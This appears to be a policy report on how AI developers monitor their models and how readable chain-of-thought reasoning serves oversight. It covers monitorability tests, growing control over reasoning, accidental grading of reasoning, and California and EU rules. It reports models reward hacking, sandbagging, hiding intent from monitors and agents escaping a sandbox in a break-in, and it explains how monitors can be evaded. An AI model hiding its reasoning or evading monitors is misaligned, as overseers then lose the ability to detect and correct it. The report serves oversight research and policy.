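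Public scrutiny of this kind works when a chatbot insults someone or invents a fact in a public reply, but it does little when an agent is working in a company's private files, because the people who could report a problem never see it. xAI acknowledged in December that it can learn only a limited amount from outside reports because most AI use is private.

Two phrases in the June version could cover an automated monitor that reads reasoning. xAI says its practice on loss of control centres on "scalable model oversight", which researchers generally use to mean supervising AI systems with the help of other AI systems. It also mentions "real-time monitoring, telemetry, and alerting" through internal tools. xAI explains neither phrase, so the document does not establish whether it has such a monitor.

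xAI's wording on where it monitors is similarly broad. It applies its risk management process "as appropriate" throughout a model's life, including training. The clauses that specifically mention monitoring, though, concern production systems and the period after release. xAI promises to test agents in sandboxes but not to monitor them during those tests. If it finds that allowing a system to keep running would greatly increase a risk, it "may" shut the system down temporarily.

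The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are sceptical of xAI's statements generally, and the institute reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is a more specific reason for caution about xAI, because the model missed a numerical target the company had already published.

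### Microsoft's abuse-monitoring clause

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) replaced a version published a year earlier. The company added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, and said new rules in Europe, California and New York prompted the update.

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". Monitoring the model itself would be a natural safeguard, but Microsoft chooses safeguards by rating each capability low, medium, high or critical, and it has not defined those levels for loss of control. It says it is still researching how to test for the risk and how much of it to accept. So no loss-of-control rating can trigger the further review and mitigation that a cyber capability rated high needs before release.

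Microsoft's framework includes monitoring in a list of example safeguards, under the heading "Monitoring, response, and remediation". Microsoft applies these measures "as appropriate", including "abuse monitoring in line with Microsoft's Product Terms." Those terms govern what customers may do, so the clause covers misuse after release. Microsoft says it also weighs safety goals against privacy and its contracts with customers, which could limit what it keeps or reads. The framework does not mention a model's chain of thought.

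Microsoft also uses "monitoring" in another sense, describing the whole framework as a "monitoring function" because it tracks whether new models are gaining dangerous abilities. Microsoft tests its most advanced models during and after training, again before deployment, and then at least every six months. These tests measure what a model can do under test conditions, but not what an agent has done in actual use.

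### Amazon's filters and threat teams

Amazon's February 2025 *Frontier Model Safety Framework* still appears to be the current version. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year but to update it only as necessary, so the lack of a new version does not break the promise. None of the framework's thresholds concerns loss of control.

Amazon lists moderation systems for model inputs and outputs among its current safeguards. The input systems "detect and either block or safely modify prompts" that contain malicious or illegal material or try to get around the model's training. A companion system blocks or changes harmful outputs. These filters work while a customer is using the model, and Amazon's framework does not extend them to training or testing.

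Amazon also writes that its threat intelligence, trust and safety, and insider threat teams are "building additional capabilities" to track skilled attackers and see how they try to defeat the security around its models. As part of its general security, it says it monitors employees' access to code and documents for unusual patterns. This internal monitoring is directed at people. It might also detect an AI agent using an employee's account, although Amazon does not discuss that possibility.

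*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon applied the framework to one model in January. It reports that external reviewers agreed the model was safe to release, and that its safeguards combine trained refusals, content filters and "continuous safeguard monitoring". That phrase suggests that Amazon checks whether the safeguards keep working after release, but does not suggest that Amazon monitors the model for deception.

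Amazon has given a fuller account of its cloud business to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Its trust-and-safety and fraud teams use automated systems, human reviewers and outside reports to find abuse on its cloud, and they block or remove the customers responsible. Its threat intelligence team tracks dozens of advanced attacker groups. This work is evidence of a substantial operation against misuse, but it covers every kind of abuse across the cloud and doesn't show how closely Amazon examines conversations with its models.

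The table compares how the four companies answer the questions of what they monitor, where and how firmly.

| Company and version | What it monitors | Where | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Misuse; agents' reasoning, for prompt injection; behaviour that could defeat oversight | Mainly in its products, with plans for testing and internal use | "Will" for cyber misuse; current example for reasoning; area of work for behaviour |
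| xAI, June 2026 | Requests, outputs and public reports; "scalable model oversight", undefined | Mainly after release | Current practice, often "as appropriate" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Abuse by customers | After release | "As appropriate" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Prompts, outputs and attackers | After release | Examples of current safeguards |

### NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver

Five more companies had published frameworks by December 2025: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the Emirati technology group G42, the coding start-up Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver. METR's comparison of the frameworks does not list monitoring as a separate element, so it does not establish whether these companies have promised to monitor their users or their models.

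The risks each company covers indicate what its monitors would need to find. Naver includes loss of control as well as misuse. Magic includes autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers, manages its own deployment and earns money to keep running. Checking customers' requests would be a poor way to detect loss of control or autonomous replication, because the model could act without receiving a harmful request.

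G42 concentrates on biological threats and cyberattacks. It lists dangerous capabilities that it "will monitor for", which in context means testing whether its models have them. Cohere covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA lists risks including weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and large-scale discrimination. Its risk categories depend partly on how independently a model acts, so an agent could receive closer attention than a chatbot.

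According to METR, Magic and G42 set capability thresholds, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. A company without thresholds can still monitor its models from the start, but its framework doesn't define a capability level at which it would have to add monitoring.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

METR counted twelve developers with a published framework in December 2025. They did not include the French company Mistral or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had both promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Twenty companies had signed by the time of METR's count, so at least eight of them had not published a framework.

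METR's count is from December 2025, so any of these companies may have published a framework since. A developer may also have given a framework to the EU's AI Office without publishing it, and Senate Bill 53 does not require smaller companies to publish one.

A developer that has published no framework for severe risks may still filter requests and ban abusive accounts on its own chatbot or cloud service. If the Chinese developers that release their models' weights promised to monitor use, the promise would cover only the copies they run themselves.

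## How much can a developer learn from a model's written reasoning?

A model's chain of thought often gives a developer better evidence of misbehaviour than the model's actions do, but the evidence is much weaker when the chain of thought is short. GPT-6 Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor and has far more control over what it writes in them. Training can also make reasoning less informative, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally trained models in a way that risked this.

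### Why the reasoning is readable

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several research groups argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning was useful but might not last. They noted that developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning affects the reward only by helping the model reach the answer, so the model has little incentive to make the reasoning look good. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved.

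A model may also have to write its reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it back, so a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar's case for monitoring Gemini relies on the same argument.

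Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks, although they don't need to. This habit is useful to a monitor, but it is less dependable than reasoning that a model has to write out, because the model could lose the habit without losing any ability. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much comes from habit.

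Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, it could include the calculations and leave out its real motive for doing them. And some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning.

### How training can spoil it

If a developer penalises bad thoughts heavily, a model can learn to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave, as OpenAI found. Such penalties are only one form of direct pressure. Korbak and colleagues also include rewards for shorter reasoning, for a particular style and for avoiding offensive content. They describe three other ways in which reasoning could become harder to monitor:

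- Much longer reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, because nothing in the reward requires a person to understand it.
- Pressure on a model's answers could spread to its reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let a model do long reasoning internally, without writing it as text.

Pressure can also build up across several training runs. If a developer reads the reasoning to find tasks on which models cheat, then repairs those tasks, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind that did not show up in the reasoning. This complicates OpenAI's policy of keeping its monitors out of the reward, since it still uses their flags to decide whether to change a training run. Ignoring those flags would make the monitors nearly useless during training, so a developer can reduce this pressure but probably can't eliminate it.

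### Scoring a monitor

To notice such a decline, a developer has to measure monitorability. OpenAI published a set of tests for this in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) examines how accurately a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This depends partly on the monitor, so a model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

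Written reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful for a monitor to follow it. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write out that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three groups, according to how the researchers establish the right answer for the monitor:

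- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the model's situation and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model. In one, the researchers tell a model that they will not deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If it then gets more questions wrong, its reasoning should show that it chose wrong answers on purpose.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of a few theorems. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to identify the method.
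- **Outcome tests** use behaviour that the researchers can label with confidence. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes every test anyway, the model must have subverted the tests.

Guan and colleagues score the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two rates. A monitor with both rates at 99% scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, while one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

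G-mean² is useful because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 transcripts. A monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0. A monitor that catches 40 of the 50 cheats and clears 931 of the 950 honest transcripts scores 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. If the next model cheats half as often and the monitor catches and clears the same proportions, its g-mean² stays the same, while other common measures would change.

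### What the first measurements showed

In almost every setting, monitors given only the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and monitors improved when they could reason for longer.

OpenAI described most of the frontier models it tested as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". But monitors did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. Guan and colleagues also found that monitorability was generally "quite low" when monitors had only actions or short reasoning, and wrote that this cast doubt on whether future AI systems could be used safely under those conditions.

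A developer can make a model easier to monitor by having it think for longer. The developer can also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can reach similar ability and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions also made it easier to monitor, mostly because of what it wrote in its reasoning before answering. OpenAI considers that result preliminary.

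Monitorability did not fall materially during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI acknowledged that two runs are little evidence about larger ones. Its tests may also be unrealistic, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

A later correction shows that such a score can easily mislead. In the sandbagging test, where models have a reason to underperform, monitorability seemed to fall late in one run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. Some of its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate by chance, and the monitor was scored lower for finding no evidence of a motive, even though there was none to find. The team now uses one part of the data to decide whether the intervention had an effect and a separate part to score the monitor.

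Smaller developers may not have the resources to use 24 environments. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes fewer resources, in which any capable language model is prompted to rate how legible the reasoning is and how completely it covers the steps to the answer. The ratings can reveal a decline in legibility or coverage, but they don't test whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

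*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a developer who bases a safety case on this monitoring must also establish which dangerous things a model can do without writing any reasoning. Even a perfect reading of the written reasoning provides no assurance about harm the model can cause without it.

### From 1.7% to 60.9%

OpenAI also measures whether models can change their reasoning when asked, which it calls controllability. The test, CoT-Control, gives a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction, and a low score is good for monitoring.

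At first, models scored very low on controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for current frontier models. Models often noticed that they were breaking the instruction but failed to follow it anyway. Control decreased further with longer reasoning, and in one open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gave a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking at a length of 10,000 characters.

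OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would remain so, and the scores did not stay low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because short reasoning is easier to control and Astra tends to write less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests of Astra and Sol.

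| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reasoning follows the instruction, at 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK institute: reasoning follows the instruction | Not reported | 48% | 93% |
| UK institute: difficulty of maths problems the model can solve without written reasoning | Not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row gives a time horizon, which is the difficulty, expressed as a length of time, of problems a model solves in half its attempts. This matters for the necessity argument because a model that can solve harder problems internally has less need to write out its reasoning. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

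The 60.9% measures what Astra can do when a user asks, using harmless instructions. It doesn't measure how much of Astra's reasoning is false or how often Astra deceives anyone. To hide something, a model would also need information about what a monitor looks for, and it would still have to complete its task.

### What changed with Astra

Astra's results on the ordinary monitorability tests are more worrying in one respect, because nobody asked the model to hide anything. Its reasoning was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty or nearly so.

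The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons for longer. One exception is a test in which a patient's stated opinion changes Astra's answers to health questions. Astra's reasoning contains what looks like an independent justification for the answer, so the monitor has trouble detecting the patient's influence. Korbak and colleagues warned about this kind of case, in which the reasoning is readable but omits the real reason for the answer.

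Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often disclosed what had influenced them. In another test, Astra scored better only because it hid a leak less skilfully. Monitors given both reasoning and actions, as in the later layers of OpenAI's live system, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

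Astra could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal the reasoning needed for complex tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

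Astra is harder to monitor, so the fall in the number of flags could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. This makes flag counts harder to compare between the two models. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests that check what the model did, so the lower monitorability doesn't invalidate the claim.

The UK institute drew a narrower conclusion than OpenAI. It found that Astra has abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time, did not test evasion directly and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. The institute could generally understand Astra's compressed style, though more phrases were unclear than before. It also intends to monitor summaries of models' reasoning during its cyber tests, but up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing in long tests.

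The decline seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

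OpenAI has since studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the researchers found that the models' reasoning has become less transparent partly because the models are more capable, and partly because of design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. This is mildly encouraging, because a company can reverse a design choice more easily than it can give up capability. The researchers also found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Greater control is therefore an early warning sign, but measuring it is a poor substitute for testing the monitor itself.

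### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let graders see reasoning that the companies later said should have been hidden. A grader is a model that reads a transcript and gives it a score, which is used to compute the reward. If the grader can see the reasoning, its score may reward or punish what the model being trained wrote there, even if nobody intended this.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic's largest known error of this kind affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

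Redwood argues that reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the 8% error. If the samples are representative, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%, though the reader must also know what to look for. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%, so a company also needs automated checks.

Redwood cites no measurement of how much the error changed Anthropic's models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, so training on answers also shapes the reasoning. Redwood also notes that the error mattered less to the conclusions of Anthropic's risk report because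 the report did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on past training and found that the company had made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

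OpenAI looked for damage from the error and found no easily measurable change in the scores that graders gave when they could see the reasoning. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and saw no difference in the monitorability score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

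Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements that a broad score could miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader punishes it each time. Since 1.5% of trajectories were affected, that would be 15 cases in a million trajectories. (Redwood's post gives a share ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its score would stay the same.

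Frontier training runs are so large that even fifteen cases in a million can exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on this question. OpenAI's own experiments mostly applied such pressure to more samples than the accident had affected and found little change, but they looked at other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had suppressed signs of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning. Even if it had, he thought a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, though the developer would lose early evidence about the model's goals.

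Redwood warns against concentrating only on these accidents. Companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning, and training pressure on answers may do more damage than grading a small share of the reasoning. A company needs a rule that keeps graders away from the chain of thought, but it could follow that rule perfectly and still end up with a model that is hard to monitor.

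### What a useful commitment would contain

A developer's promise to read a model's reasoning has little value if training has made that reasoning uninformative. A better commitment would keep the reasoning out of training rewards, require the developer to measure regularly how well the reasoning can be monitored, and specify what the developer will do when reading it is no longer informative.

OpenAI has gone furthest on the first two. In March 2026 it referred to its "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly to" the reasoning of its frontier models. In April, Guan and colleagues wrote more cautiously that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong" direct pressure. The second wording would allow an accident like the one with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and neither covers indirect pressure. Both statements appear in posts, not in OpenAI's safety frameworks.

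OpenAI also promised in those posts to report controllability and monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. The monitorability promise holds only while this kind of monitoring remains important to OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI kept both promises for Astra, even though the results were unfavourable. But it has not said what score would make it delay a model or change its training.

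| Developer | Keeping reasoning out of rewards | Measuring monitorability | Fallback if reasoning becomes uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Ongoing commitment" in one post, an aim in another | Promises to report it in system cards | Uses activation probes, but promises none |
| Google | No promise in its framework | Studies it, with no promise in its framework | No promise; removed the level at which monitoring would no longer be enough |
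| Anthropic | No promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy | No promise in that policy | Reports evidence from models' internal workings, but ties none of it to a loss of readable reasoning |
| Meta | No ban, but will disclose evidence that training obscured reasoning | Will work to maintain monitorability | No promise |

The frameworks of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon contain none of the three.

One argument against an absolute ban on training the chain of thought is that rewarding good reasoning could make some models much safer, which Korbak and colleagues consider plausible but far from clear. They would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. A commitment could ban such training by default but allow exceptions if the company publishes its reasons, along with measurements from before and after. It should also require the company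 to search for accidental exposure of the chain of thought to training, since OpenAI and Anthropic both broke their own intended practice without noticing.

Activation probes are the most obvious fallback because they don't depend on what a model writes. But OpenAI's live system uses them mainly to decide what a reviewing model should read, so the company would have to show that they work even when the written reasoning contains no evidence for the reviewer to confirm. Tests of monitors given only a model's actions would show how much protection remained without probes or written reasoning.

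A developer can also change the model. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier version from the same training run if monitorability has fallen, or rejecting a new design that hides reasoning. Astra's results suggest an easier step, requiring longer reasoning for sensitive work, although this would not have closed the gap in every test. A developer could commit to taking one of these steps whenever the model's score fell below a published level, and to keeping the model away from sensitive systems until the score recovered. No developer's framework includes such a commitment.

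## Who checks whether developers keep their commitments?

California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it does not itself require them to read their models' chains of thought. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and mentions reading chains of thought only as an example of how to do so. Outside researchers also grade the companies, mostly from documents the companies wrote themselves.

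### What California requires in a framework

Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The text that AGORA reproduces requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards for models that reach them, the use of third parties to test those safeguards, and the response to serious incidents. The company must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight.

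These duties concern catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act therefore covers misalignment only where the possible harm is on that scale.

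The act lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets no standard for most of them. A company has to describe how it handles a model that evades oversight, but it can choose its own method and level of coverage. Once it publishes the framework, it has to comply with it. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty depends on the breach's severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of that revenue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a year of missing monitoring was one violation or many.

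Legislators considered stricter versions of the law. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Another describes a draft that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted text does not require audits. With each new model, large developers must report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but they can report that none were.

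Employees may be best placed to notice a broken commitment. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes people who run a monitoring system. They can report a breach of the act to the attorney general, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on any investigation. The act doesn't protect contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

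New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the EU code says about chain of thought

The duties in the EU's AI Act are mandatory, but the Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance with them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. The main passages on chain of thought differ in how much they require:

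- **Safeguards.** Signatories must adopt appropriate ones. The last of eight examples is "other emerging safety mitigations, such as for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning".
- **Monitoring after release.** Signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring". One of eleven example methods is to monitor features that outsiders cannot see, "e.g. hidden chains-of-thought".
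- **Reports to the AI Office.** Signatories must report material changes in risk. One example is information about whether safeguards still work, such as a chain of thought becoming "less legible by humans".
- **Outside evaluators.** Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the chains of thought of their most capable released models, "if available".

Signatories must monitor their models after release, and reading chains of thought is one way to do so. They must "take into account" the eleven methods, so a company has to consider chain-of-thought monitoring but can choose another method. A framework document from METR (2025) likewise presents chain-of-thought transparency as an example, introducing it with "such as".

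The duty could become stricter without any change to the text. Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which they define as going beyond best practice. OpenAI and Google both say they monitor their agents' reasoning. The AI Office could argue that a signatory with similar models should do the same unless it uses an equally good measure. A company could reply that some recent models' reasoning has become less informative.

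The access for outside evaluators may matter more in practice, because an evaluator who can read the raw reasoning can test how well a monitor would work instead of relying on the score in a system card. Signatories must also provide the model version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. But they don't have to provide this access for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed, and evaluators who get access still cannot see what the model has done inside the company.

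"Post-market" monitoring begins when a company puts a model on the market, so it leaves out training, testing and earlier internal use, where other duties apply. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including the risk of losing control of it, and may continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also keep the model in a sandbox, or use a safeguard that achieves the same end, to stop it from copying its own weights out of the company. The Code therefore has stricter requirements for containing models than for reading their reasoning.

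### Who has signed

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the passages above also apply to it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta said it would not sign because the Code restricts innovation.

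A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act, but it can use other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same overview says the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 by requesting information, gaining access to models or recalling them. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the Code, even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

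The AI Office sees more than the public does. Signatories give it their full frameworks and a report on each model, which must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. At least once a year while a model is on the market, signatories must also conduct their own review of whether they have followed their frameworks and record any failures.

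### Would a company have to report an escape?

California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

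The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably fits none of these well. It caused no known injuries, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in that evaluation, so the agents had no such monitor to deceive. The state could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by escaping from an isolated environment, but it would also have to show that they deceived the company to do so.

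The EU code covers this kind of event more clearly, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a research model that a company has never put on the European market.

Under both systems, the deadline starts when the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors less will have less to report. The public may learn little in either case. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

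### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of California's law concerned safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in the first week of February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) rates it High in biology but not in AI self-improvement. The model was also the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The main table of OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment of models with that rating.

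The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI argued that its framework did not require the safeguards, because they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It did not claim that they were in place. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

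OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

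The critics' reading of the table is better, because the table ties the safeguards to High cyber capability and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that loses track of a task after a few minutes is less likely to defeat a monitoring system. But if OpenAI intended autonomy to be a condition, it could have added that to the framework before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

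The act's good-faith exception might not help OpenAI either, because it covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow a framework. A court might still consider an honest misreading when judging how severe the breach was.

The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and the dispute appears unresolved. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on other laws, so it may not settle what the clause means. Fortune (2026) reports that after the break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

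In this case, outsiders could compare the framework with the system card and see that the two did not match. The clause concerns internal deployment, but they could not see how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model or what was monitoring it. OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents only in March, a month after the complaint.

### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public documents, test results and answers to a survey, and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. One indicator covers companies' internal monitoring and control of their models, and three of the survey questions are about internal deployment.

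| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the written frameworks, also put Anthropic first and gave low marks overall. The two exercises used different methods, so their agreement makes the ranking more credible. But both relied heavily on what companies had published, so a company that monitors its models well but says little about it would score badly in both.

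The index can also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's expanded monitoring and xAI's current framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but the other four did not. The institute cannot easily verify the answers.

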